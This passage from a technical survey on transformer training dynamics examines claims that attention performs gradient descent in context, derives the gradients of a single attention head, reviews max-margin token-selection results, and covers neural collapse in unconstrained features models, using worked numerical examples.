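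The step size also matters, because steps of size 1 can raise the loss, while gradient flow never does. Suppose the toy model's readout rows were $(1, 3)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -3)$, and the next word was "cat". One update would move the second entry of the hidden state from 1 to −1.84, past the best value of zero, and raise the loss from 3.05 to 5.54. Smaller steps would avoid this, but the derivation does not guarantee that a transformer's steps are small.

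Actor and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis uses the same weights in every block, whereas each layer of a standard transformer has its own, and that it leaves out the feed-forward network and the normalization layers. They leave a check of multi-head attention to future work. They also see the sparsity of one-hot labels as indirect support for superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. But sparse labels don't imply sparse hidden states, and the derivation doesn't connect the two.

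### Labels from the prompt

The problem of the missing label disappears if the loss comes from examples in the prompt whose answers are given. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, work this out for prompts of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $y_i$ is a category. Their model has a function $f$ whose value at an input acts like a hidden state, so the score of category $c$ is $w_c \cdot f(x)$. One step of gradient descent on the examples' cross-entropy changes $f$ at any input $x_j$ by

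$$\Delta f(x_j) = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( w_{y_i} - \sum_c p_c(x_i)\, w_c \Big)\, \kappa(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The bracket is the same difference that drives Actor and colleagues' flow, but it is computed at the examples. The kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two inputs are, and so determines how much each example's error affects the prediction for a new input. The new input's own answer never appears.

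Self-attention can carry these errors between positions. However, the softmax average of the category vectors changes after each step, so Wang and colleagues add a cross-attention layer, which standard language models don't have, to recompute it. When they trained a model with this structure on children's stories, GPT-4o rated its writing about as highly as that of a comparable transformer with far more parameters. This shows that the design works, but not that ordinary transformers learn to do the same thing.

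The extra layer is unnecessary with squared error, because the prediction is $f(x)$ and no softmax average has to be recomputed. Von Oswald and colleagues studied this case. They trained single attention layers without a softmax on regression tasks with ten examples in ten dimensions. After a rescaling, the trained weights matched weights they had built by hand to perform a gradient descent step. The trained layer also did as well as gradient descent on inputs from a wider range than in training. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, once the researchers had tuned its learning rates and one further parameter per step. The match was worse with a softmax.

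*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, explains part of this mathematically. For a single attention layer without a softmax, trained on random regression tasks with Gaussian inputs, the lowest training loss belongs to weights that carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. That is a step multiplied by a matrix, which makes it longer in some directions than in others. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the multiplier is proportional to

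$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

for prompts with $n$ examples. With many examples this approaches $1/\lambda_i$, and with few examples the steps are more cautious. The formula thus predicts a property of the trained weights from the statistics of the training data, which Actor and colleagues' derivation does not do. According to the same paper, Zhang and colleagues separately proved in 2023 that training reaches this minimum. For deeper models, apart from a restricted two-layer case, Ahn and colleagues prove only that the gradient vanishes, or comes arbitrarily close to vanishing, at weights that carry out such steps. They don't prove that these weights are the best ones or that training finds them.

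### Logistic regression with a softmax

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found an exact construction that keeps the softmax. Each example has a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1, and a linear classifier $\theta$ is right about it if $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive, where $z_i = y_i x_i$. They use the exponential loss,

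$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}, \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i} z_i .$$

Dividing the gradient by the loss turns the exponentials into softmax weights, so a step of this normalized gradient descent is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta \cdot z_j}}\, z_i .$$

An attention head makes exactly this change if $\theta$ is stored at the last position and acts as the query, with $-z_i$ as the keys and $\alpha z_i$ as the values. The main objections to Actor and colleagues' update don't apply here, because the softmax runs over the keys, the layer adds its output, and the labels come from the prompt.

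The head gives the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins, so $\theta$ turns towards the maximum-margin direction as it passes through more layers. After $L$ layers, its distance from that direction is at most of order $\log n/(\alpha L)$. Plain gradient descent converges much more slowly, because its error shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Zhang and Cao also prove that training can find such weights. They train one layer, starting from zero, to reproduce one plain gradient descent step, using Gaussian inputs with standard deviation $\sigma$. Throughout training, the weights keep the form of the construction, with only two free numbers. These converge to values close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1, where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate of the plain step. The layer therefore learns normalized gradient descent, even though its training targets come from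 an unnormalized step.

On these random inputs, the loss before the step is usually close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so dividing by the loss and multiplying by this constant nearly cancel. The layer therefore comes as close to plain gradient descent as its softmax allows. This is a simpler explanation than Zhang and Cao's suggestion that transformers may discover algorithms other than the one that supervises them.

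When the trained layer was applied repeatedly to prompts with 500 examples in 20 or 30 dimensions, the results stayed close to those of normalized descent, even when the inputs followed a different distribution from the training inputs. The setting is far from language modelling, because the training target is a classifier instead of the next token. The exact match also depends on the exponential loss, because dividing the gradient of cross-entropy by the loss doesn't give softmax weights.

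### The dispute over pretrained models

Small models trained on regression tasks can't show what language models do. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald claimed to have explained the mechanism only for the simple problems studied, and mentioned looking for a way to test the idea in pretrained models.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that earlier work had mostly shown that some weights can carry out gradient descent, not that pretraining produces them. They point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99 percent of the entries in LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer are. This is weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match,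 and matrices with few zeros can have the same product.

Shen and colleagues' evidence about order is stronger. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, and its predictions changed with the order. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, so the two can't match exactly. But a causal mask makes some dependence on order likely even in a model that approximates gradient descent, since earlier examples can't draw on later ones. They also found that fine-tuning models on the examples changed the output probabilities differently from putting the examples in the prompt. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

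It is also uncertain whether small models trained to do regression in context carry out a regression algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a finding by Hill and colleagues that transformers trained to do least-squares regression in context failed when the distribution of the prompts changed. A model that carried out the algorithm should still have worked on the new prompts.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, by Dai and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence about pretrained models. They gave 12 language models sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state changes over time and emits symbols. As the prompts grew longer, the language models generally came closer to the best possible predictions, but no single algorithm matched their predictions in every setting.

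In one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, they then looked for the intermediate results of several candidate algorithms in the hidden states, and replaced them with the results for a different prompt. When the model had to infer the unseen state over a long stretch, replacing the output of a linear predictor fitted to the last four symbols had the largest effect. Replacing bigram predictions had almost no effect.

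Dai and colleagues conclude that language models seem to learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their evidence supports "finite-window" better than "gradient-descent-like". Gradient descent can fit such a linear predictor, but so can other methods, such as solving the regression directly. The error in recovering the predictor's coefficients also rose through the middle layers and fell only in the last ten or so, whereas one would expect it to fall steadily with depth if each layer carried out one descent step.

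### What a match of form shows

Much of the resemblance between attention and gradient descent follows from a single identity. For any vectors $k_1, k_2, \ldots$,

$$\nabla_h \log \sum_j e^{k_j \cdot h} = \sum_j \frac{e^{k_j \cdot h}}{\sum_r e^{k_r \cdot h}}\, k_j .$$

The right side is softmax attention with identical keys and values. Cross-entropy contains a log-sum-exp of the logits, so this average appears in the gradient at the final hidden state of any network that ends in a linear readout and a softmax, even one without attention. The matching form in Actor and colleagues' derivation is therefore not evidence that a transformer's layers lower the cross-entropy.

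In the forum discussion, a commenter called nostalgebraist similarly objected that von Oswald and colleagues' constructed layer can lower only squared error and can't be redirected to another loss. If that is enough to make something an optimizer, nostalgebraist argued, then every program is one, because its behaviour always maximizes some function. But the objection has less force against the claim that a layer carries out descent steps on one particular loss. Von Oswald and colleagues tested that claim by comparing trained weights with constructed ones, and the two might not have matched.

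Other assumptions lead to the same formula. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* starts from a maximum-entropy model of language, the most random one that matches certain averages. In this model, an attention head is the gradient of the log-probability of the last token's vector. If the attention free energy is one of the fixed averages, the values depend on the keys. Fixing the attention cross-moment instead allows a separate value matrix, as in real transformers.

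Actor and colleagues' linear model likewise uses the same vectors as keys and values, so it doesn't explain why a transformer should have separate matrices for them. It also doesn't predict what those matrices will contain after training, which depends on the gradients they receive.

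## The gradients of a single attention head, and where they lead

Gradient descent trains an attention head by changing its scores, which determine where the head attends, and its value vectors, which determine what it passes on. Agarwal and colleagues derive the gradients for both in a model made of one head and a readout. Several other papers prove where many steps of gradient descent lead in simpler settings, mostly with the value vectors held fixed.

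### Which scores rise

Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $g_i$ at position $i$. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the output goes straight to the readout, so $u_i = W^\top(p_i - y_i)$. In a deeper network, $u_i$ is the gradient passed back by the later layers, and the rest of the derivation is the same.

Since the output is the mixture $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, raising the attention weight on position $j$ changes the loss at the rate

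$$b_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j .$$

If $b_{ij}$ is negative, more of $v_j$ would lower the loss. Agarwal and colleagues call $b_{ij}$ the compatibility, which is slightly misleading because a high compatibility makes the prediction worse.

An attention weight can't rise on its own, because the weights sum to one. Raising the score $s_{ij}$ raises $\alpha_{ij}$ and lowers all the other weights of that query:

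$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ir}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ir}\,(\delta_{rj} - \alpha_{ij}),$$

where $\delta_{rj}$ is 1 if $r = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $b_{ir}$ and summing over $r$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_r \alpha_{ir} b_{ir}\Big).$$

The sum is the average compatibility under the current attention weights. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a score rises when its value vector would reduce the loss by more than this average, and falls when the reduction would be smaller.

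Suppose a query splits its attention evenly between two positions with compatibilities 1 and −1. The average compatibility is 0, and the score gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. A step of size 1 lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, so the second score is now 1 higher than the first. The second weight rises from 0.5 to $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$.

The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ makes a confident mistake hard to correct. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the gradients would be 0.02 and −0.02, about 25 times smaller, even though the head would be attending almost entirely to the wrong position.

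### How values follow attention

The gradient for a value vector is simpler. Every query that attends to position $j$ contributes its own $u_i$, in proportion to its attention:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, u_i .$$

Gradient descent therefore moves the value against the errors of the queries that use it. A single change helps all those queries if their errors require similar corrections, but if the corrections are opposite, the change is a compromise between them.

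In the toy model from the first section, the query at "cat" gives "the" a weight of 0.75 and "cat" a weight of 0.25. Their values are $(1.2, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0)$, and $u = (0, 1.575)$. Both compatibilities are zero, so on the first step the values receive a gradient but the scores do not. With a learning rate of 0.5, and counting only the prediction of "sat", the value of "the" moves to $(1.2, -0.59)$ and that of "cat" to $(0.4, -0.20)$. The probability of "sat" rises from 9 to 18 percent.

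On the next step the compatibilities are −0.78 and −0.26, so the score of "the" now rises and that of "cat" falls. The value of "the" became more useful only because "the" started with more attention. More attention will bring it larger updates, which will make it more useful still. Agarwal and colleagues describe this feedback loop and conclude that values come to serve distinct groups of queries, while attention concentrates on those values.

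The loop favours positions that already have attention, and the effect grows with the square of the attention weight. If a value gets most of its attention from one query, a small gradient step on that value lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\,\alpha_{ij}^2 \lVert u_i \rVert^2$. "The" has three times the weight of "cat", so updating its value lowers the loss by about nine times as much.

### The analogy with expectation-maximization

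Expectation-maximization (EM) is an algorithm for fitting clusters to data. It alternates between calculating each cluster's responsibility for each data point and moving each cluster's centre to the average of the points, weighted by those responsibilities. Agarwal and colleagues compare attention weights to the responsibilities and value vectors to the centres.

They call the analogy "an interpretive framework" and don't derive an objective that the procedure is guaranteed to improve. EM works because it has such an objective. Attention also differs from EM because a head computes its weights before the next token is available, whereas a cluster's responsibility in EM depends on how well the cluster explains the observed data point. An EM centre moves to an average of the data, while a value takes a small step to reduce errors that change as soon as the prediction does.

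Agarwal and colleagues use the analogy to explain why attention patterns often settle early while the values keep changing. When all of a query's compatibilities are equal, its score gradients are zero, but $u_i$ may not be, so the values can still change. However, the next update usually makes the compatibilities unequal, because it changes $b_{ij}$ by about $-\eta\,\alpha_{ij}\lVert u_i\rVert^2$, which differs between positions with different weights. In the toy model, two equal compatibilities became unequal after one step. Attention more likely settles because one weight has come close to 1, which makes every score gradient small whether or not the compatibilities are equal.

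### The sticky Markov chain

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of 2,000 symbols from a vocabulary of eight. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes, more often to a nearby symbol than to a distant one. The input at each position is a noisy vector for the previous symbol. They trained a single head for 1,000 steps under two schedules, using five random seeds for each. Standard gradient descent used a learning rate of 0.01 for all weights, and the "EM-like" schedule raised it to 0.1 for the value matrix only.

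| | EM-like | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 1.970 | 2.058 |
| Accuracy | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Steps to reach the standard run's final loss | 430 | 1,000 |

The lowest possible loss is 1.829, or slightly more because of the noise. Guessing all eight symbols with equal probability gives a loss of $\ln 8 = 2.079$. So the standard run had closed only about 8 percent of the gap between guessing and the optimum, and the EM-like run about 44 percent. Without the noise, predicting that the last symbol will repeat would be right 30 percent of the time, more often than either model.

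The EM-like schedule computes all the gradients at once and applies them together, like the standard schedule, and differs only in using a tenfold learning rate for the values. Despite its name, it doesn't alternate between two steps. The experiment shows that a barely trained model improves when the learning rate for its values is higher. There was no run that used 0.1 for all the weights, so it isn't clear that the values in particular needed the higher rate.

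### Values and scores share their weights

The formulas so far treat every value vector as a free parameter. In a transformer, $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the input vector at position $j$ and all positions share the matrix $W_V$. Write $G_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij} u_i$ for the value gradient. The gradient for the matrix is $\sum_j G_j x_j^\top$, and a step on the matrix changes the value at position $k$ by

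$$\Delta v_k = -\eta \sum_j (x_j \cdot x_k)\, G_j .$$

The gradient at one position therefore also changes the value at every other position whose input is not perpendicular to that position's input. The free-value rule, $\Delta v_k = -\eta\, G_k$, holds exactly only if the inputs are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1.

The toy model's inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are orthonormal. If the input for "cat" were $(0.6, 0.8)$ and everything else stayed the same, the second entry of its value would fall by 0.55 instead of 0.20, and the second entry of the value for "the" would fall by 0.71 instead of 0.59. The difference between the two changes would shrink from 0.39 to 0.16, which would weaken the feedback loop. In practice some inputs must overlap, because a space with $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ perpendicular vectors. Agarwal and colleagues' Markov chain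 already has 2,000 inputs with 20 entries each, and real training uses one matrix for every sequence in the corpus.

Like values, scores can't change independently of one another. They depend on the products of queries and keys, which also come from shared matrices, so a change that corrects one query's attention also alters the attention of every similar query. The formulas for the gradients remain exact, and Agarwal and colleagues give the matrix version as well, but it is only approximately true that each value specializes separately for the queries that use it.

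The gradients are even further from showing that training produces Bayesian inference, in which a model updates the probabilities it assigns to hidden facts as the context grows. Agarwal and colleagues write that the gradient dynamics "reliably construct" such computations, but the same gradient identities hold at every step of every run, including runs that fail or memorize noise. In their first simulation, the five inputs and their targets were random, so there was nothing to infer, and attention still sharpened within about 100 steps.

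Cross-entropy favours Bayesian predictions because accurate probabilities minimize it, but this is true for any architecture and doesn't guarantee that training finds them. Experiments on small trained models in a companion paper, rather than these formulas, provide the evidence that training can.

### Following the feedback loop to its end

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, come closest to solving the loop itself. They study a single query whose scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$ are all free parameters. The head's output should point in a fixed direction $\beta$, and the loss is the logistic loss, the two-label form of cross-entropy. Let $r_j = \beta \cdot v_j$ measure how far value $j$ points in the right direction. Under gradient flow,

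$$\frac{dr_j}{dt} = \gamma\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2\,\alpha_j, \qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt} = \gamma\,\alpha_j\Big(r_j - \sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability the model still gives to the wrong label. These are Agarwal and colleagues' two gradients for one query whose error always has the same direction. They resemble replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which types with above-average fitness spread at the expense of the others.

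Suppose all scores start equal and the $r_j$ all differ. Varre and colleagues prove that the position that starts with the largest $r_j$ keeps the largest, that the gaps between the $r_j$ widen, and that this position's attention weight converges to 1. The task doesn't require attention to concentrate on one position, since any fixed mixture could bring the loss towards zero as the values grow. The position also doesn't have to contain any special information, because a small advantage in the random starting weights can be enough.

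Attention concentrates slowly because $\gamma$ shrinks as the model improves. The total push on the scores grows only like $\log t$, and the proven bound on the losing weights relative to the winning weight falls like $1/\log t$. With a squared-error loss, the error shrinks so quickly that the total push is finite, and attention concentrates only partially. Varre and colleagues also observed a weaker effect when the head's output had to match a target probability distribution. With a sigmoid in place of the softmax, they didn't observe this effect, because a sigmoid doesn't compare each position with the average.

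They looked for the same bias in a task where every token in a sequence reveals the label, so any attention pattern would work. In a transformer with one layer and one head, changing a single token easily flipped the prediction, as expected if the head relied on very few tokens. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, whose attention concentrated on different tokens.

### Selecting the best token with fixed values

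If the values are fixed, some positions are more useful than others, and we can ask whether training directs attention to them. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers sequences with one of two labels, $Y = 1$ or $-1$. A single trainable query vector $q$ attends to the keys $k_t$, and a fixed linear readout $w$ turns the mixture of token vectors $x_t$ into a prediction. A token's usefulness is $Y\,(w \cdot x_t)$, which measures how strongly the prediction would favour the correct label if that token received all the attention.

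A mixture can't be more useful than its best ingredient, so the loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the most useful token. The softmax approaches that only as the scores grow without limit. The query must therefore grow forever, as the readout does on separable data, and what can converge is its direction. The natural candidate is the shortest $q$ that separates the best token from all the others by a margin of at least 1:

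$$q \cdot (k_{i,\text{best}} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every other position } t \text{ in every sequence } i .$$

In an attention head, the exponential that gives more weight to small margins comes from the softmax, rather than from the loss as in the readout. Tarzanagh and colleagues' results therefore hold for any smooth decreasing loss, even a linear one.

They prove convergence to this direction in general only for the regularization path, a substitute for gradient descent that finds the query of length at most $R$ with the lowest loss and then lets $R$ grow. The proof requires a unique best token in each sequence and a query that can separate the best tokens from the rest. To prove convergence for gradient descent from any starting point, they also assume that all the other tokens in a sequence are equally useful and that there is only one training sequence. According to the paper,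 the restriction to one sequence cannot be relaxed.

Gradient descent can otherwise settle on the wrong token. Take one sequence and a query that is a single number, with these tokens:

| Token | Key | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 3 |

Starting from $q = 0$, where all three tokens get equal attention, gradient descent moves $q$ towards C, the best token. At $q = 3$, B gets 95 percent of the attention, A gets 4.7 percent, and C gets 0.2 percent. The gradient for each token's score has that token's attention weight as a factor, so taking attention from A affects the update more than giving it to C. With a linear loss, descent increases $q$ at a rate of 0.036, and attention converges to B although C is three times as useful.

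Tarzanagh and colleagues call B locally optimal because it only has to score higher than its neighbours, the tokens that lie exactly on the margin when B is the chosen one. Here A is the only neighbour. They prove that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for any locally optimal choice, as long as the query starts close enough to that direction and has a large enough norm. When the readout is also trained, they have results only for the regularization path and list joint gradient descent as an open problem.

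### Training the query and key matrices

The query in a transformer depends on the token at its position, which Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) take into account in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*. The score of token $x_t$ for a query token $z$ is now $x_t^\top M z$, where $M$ combines the key and query matrices. The readout is still fixed, and the labels are still 1 or −1. The regularization path for $M$ converges to the direction of the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) that satisfies

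$$(x_{i,\text{best}} - x_{it})^\top M z_i \ge 1$$

for every other token in every sequence.

A transformer learns the key and query matrices separately, so the path favours a different solution, the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). It therefore tends towards matrices of low rank. Two models that compute the same function can thus reach different solutions because they store their weights differently. Gradient descent showed both tendencies in the paper's experiments.

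A separating matrix exists for almost all datasets if the dimension of the token vectors is at least the number of training sequences and at least the number of tokens per sequence minus one. A language model is trained on far more sequences than its hidden state has dimensions, so this result doesn't guarantee that a separating matrix exists for its training data. In experiments with five sequences of five tokens, the share of random trials that reached the globally best direction approached 100 percent as the dimension grew. This is conjectured to hold in general, but global convergence has been proved only under conditions on the first gradient and on the path that training then takes.

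*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves convergence from any starting direction, with a rate, but needs strong assumptions about the data. Token vectors must be nearly perpendicular, except that the best tokens for the same label must be similar. All other tokens in a sequence must be equally useful, and the initial weights must be small. Gradient descent must also be normalized so that every step has the same length. After $t$ steps, the cosine of the angle between $M$ and its limit is then within order $t^{-3/4}$ of 1. When the readout is also trained, on a particular kind of Gaussian data with decreasing step sizes, the distance between the directions of $M$ and its limit falls only like $1/\log t$.

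### From two labels to the next token

A language model has to choose among thousands of tokens, and several may be right. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) handle this case with a head that can only copy. Each token's value is its embedding, and the fixed readout gives each embedding a score of 1 for its own token and 0 for any other. A token's probability is then the total attention on its occurrences in the context, so they assume that the correct next token always appears there. Under these assumptions the loss is convex in $M$, so gradient descent can't settle on a poor local solution.

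For each possible last token, Li and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from every observed next token to every token in its context. Suppose the training text contains two contexts that end in "the":

- "the cat saw the dog and the", followed by "cat"
- "the dog saw the cat and the", followed by "dog"

Arrows run in both directions between "cat" and "dog", so neither has strict priority over the other. Both have arrows to "saw", "and" and "the", with no arrows back, so both rank above these three.

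Gradient descent splits $M$ into a part that grows without limit and a part that converges, much like the split Thrampoulidis found in the readout. The first part grows in the maximum-margin direction that puts "cat" and "dog" above the other tokens without favouring either. The convergent part determines how the head divides its attention between the two. If no token has strict priority over any other, $M$ stays finite.

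The same would probably happen to most nouns in a large corpus. Almost any two words that can follow "the" would be linked by arrows in both directions, perhaps through other words. The head would then learn to ignore tokens that never follow the last one and spread its attention over all the plausible candidates instead of concentrating it on one.

In 100 tests on small random datasets, the cosine similarity between the trained matrix and the predicted direction averaged about 0.987 after 4,000 steps of normalized gradient descent. When Li and colleagues removed the restrictive readout, training again often ended at locally optimal choices.

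### Learning the embeddings too

All these results take the token vectors as given. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the embeddings from a random start, so which tokens matter must be learned during training. The task is again binary classification, with a trainable query vector and a fixed output vector $w$.

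For each token $s$, let $f_s$ be the number of times it occurs in positive sequences minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, its embedding is

$$E_s \approx E_s^{\text{start}} + \frac{\eta}{2}\, f_s\, w .$$

This follows from the value gradient. At the start, all tokens get nearly equal attention and both labels get a probability of about one half. Each occurrence of a token therefore moves its embedding by the same amount, towards $w$ in a positive sequence and away from it in a negative one, so the trained embedding depends directly on how often the token occurs in each kind of sequence.

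Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train the query with gradient flow. They assume that each sequence contains exactly one informative token, meaning one that occurs only with that sequence's label, and that every other token is equally common with both labels. They also assume that the direction of the query converges. The limiting direction then selects all the informative tokens, and it has the largest margin of any direction that selects the same tokens. It may also select some uninformative tokens unless a further condition on the margins holds.

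The proof needs an enormous learning rate for the first step and an even larger number of dimensions. Even for two sequences of two tokens each, the stated condition requires more than $10^{44}$ dimensions. But the pattern also appears in ordinary training. In small models with all parameters trained on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, words more typical of positive reviews had embeddings further along $w$, and words strongly typical of either positive or negative reviews received more attention. The pattern also held in a two-layer model. The paper acknowledges that the pattern concerns only single-word frequencies, not the relations between words.

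### Whether language models get near the limit

No language model meets the assumptions of these theorems, because its values, readout and embeddings all train together and the most useful token can change as they do. Even when the assumptions hold, training approaches the limit slowly. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives a maximum-margin theorem for a minimal attention model trained with squared error, where the norm of the key-query matrix grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, ignoring constant factors, the token with the next-highest weight still has about 3 percent of the chosen token's weight after a thousand steps and 0.1 percent after a million. Attention can therefore look almost completely concentrated long before the weights reach their final direction.

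Most of the theorems also concern gradient descent, whereas practitioners often use Adam or Muon. Gronich and Vardi's *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that these optimizers maximize margins defined by other norms. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's implicit bias also depends on the learning rate schedule. Gronich and Vardi's theorems assume that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Softmax attention violates this assumption, so the theorems don't cover it. Still, the limit for a head trained with Adam may well differ from the one for gradient descent.

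Trained models show the sparse attention expected from the theory. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer on small images for 400 epochs, and its attention became sparser as the norm of the last layer's key-query matrix grew. Varre and colleagues compared two language models with 7 billion weights each, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, matched in hyperparameters and computing power. The softmax model put a much larger share of each head's attention on a single token. Neither group compared the direction of the weights with a maximum-margin solution.

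Sparse attention is weak evidence that heads select the most useful token. Many heads in language models direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, a pattern known as an attention sink. The feedback loop in Varre and colleagues' model can produce a sink from a small initial lead, even when no position is more informative than the others. Other researchers have suggested that sinks turn a head off when its output would not be useful.

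## Models in which word and context vectors are both trained

A theory of features has to let the hidden states change along with the readout. The simplest way to do this is to leave out the network that computes the hidden states and give each distinct context its own vector, which gradient descent changes directly. Theorists call this the unconstrained features model, where "features" means the whole hidden state. They often call the hidden states "context vectors" and the rows of the readout "word vectors".

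Let the columns of $H$ be the context vectors, so that $WH$ contains the logits. If all contexts are equally common, gradient flow gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = (Y - P)\,H^\top, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = W^\top (Y - P),$$

where each column of $Y$ holds the observed next-token frequencies for one context and the same column of $P$ holds the model's probabilities. These are the two gradients at the readout from the first section, now acting together. The loss is no longer convex, because the logits are products of two trained quantities. As Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, point out, this is also a two-layer linear network in which the input for each context is a vector with a single 1.

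### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a pattern they called neural collapse in image classifiers trained long after they had stopped making errors on the training set. The hidden states of all images with the same label converged to a single vector, and the vectors for different labels ended up equally long and equally far apart. The readout rows took on the same arrangement. The unconstrained features model can explain this pattern.

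Suppose there are $K$ tokens, and each is the only continuation of $n$ contexts. As in the readout problem, the vectors grow forever, and the natural candidate for their direction is a maximum-margin solution:

$$\min \; \tfrac12 \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot h_i \ge 1$$

for every context $i$, where $c$ is its next token and $c'$ is any other token.

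The solution takes only a few lines. Let $\bar w$ be the average readout row. Averaging the constraints for one context over all $K$ tokens, with $c$ itself contributing zero, gives $(w_c - \bar w) \cdot h_i \ge (K-1)/K$. Summed over all $nK$ contexts, the left side must therefore be at least $n(K-1)$. But for any two vectors,

$$x \cdot y \le \tfrac12 \left( \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt n\, \lVert y \rVert^2 \right),$$

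with equality only if $x = \sqrt n\, y$. Applying this to $x = w_c - \bar w$ and $y = h_i$ shows that the sum is at most $\sqrt n$ times the quantity being minimized. That quantity is therefore at least $\sqrt n\,(K-1)$, and it equals this bound only if $\bar w = 0$, every $h_i$ equals $w_c/\sqrt n$, and every margin is exactly 1. Solving these equations gives

$$\lVert w_c \rVert^2 = \sqrt n\,\frac{K-1}{K}, \qquad w_c \cdot w_{c'} = -\frac{\sqrt n}{K}, \qquad \cos(w_c, w_{c'}) = -\frac{1}{K-1} .$$

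All contexts with the same next token share one vector, which points in the same direction as that token's readout row. The angle between any two tokens' vectors is 120 degrees in a vocabulary of three tokens and almost exactly 90 degrees in a vocabulary of 50,000. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) gives the same formula for the angles.

This derivation identifies the best solution but doesn't show that training finds it. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that, with a penalty on the size of the vectors, every minimum has this form and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point. Ji and colleagues had shown only that, without a penalty, gradient flow approaches a stationary direction of the maximum-margin problem, and that direction could have been a saddle.

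Garrod and colleagues closed this gap for certain starting weights. Their result requires that the number of tokens be a power of two and that the initial logits consist of components that each divide the tokens in half. They prove that these divisions don't change during training. Each component grows at a rate proportional to its current strength times the probability that the model gives to tokens in the wrong half. This probability can depend on all the components, so they don't grow independently, but the model always reaches neural collapse.

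With eight or more tokens, some starting weights first take the model further from collapse, and some keep it near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time. Small random starting weights usually avoid both in practice, but the convergence proof doesn't cover them.

Neural collapse limits the features that hidden states can represent. A fully collapsed hidden state encodes the next token and nothing else about the context. Richer structure requires contexts that share some but not all of their possible continuations.

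### The matrix of what can follow

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to contexts with several possible next tokens. The paper derives its predictions from a table $S$ with one row per word and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centered matrix $\tilde S$.

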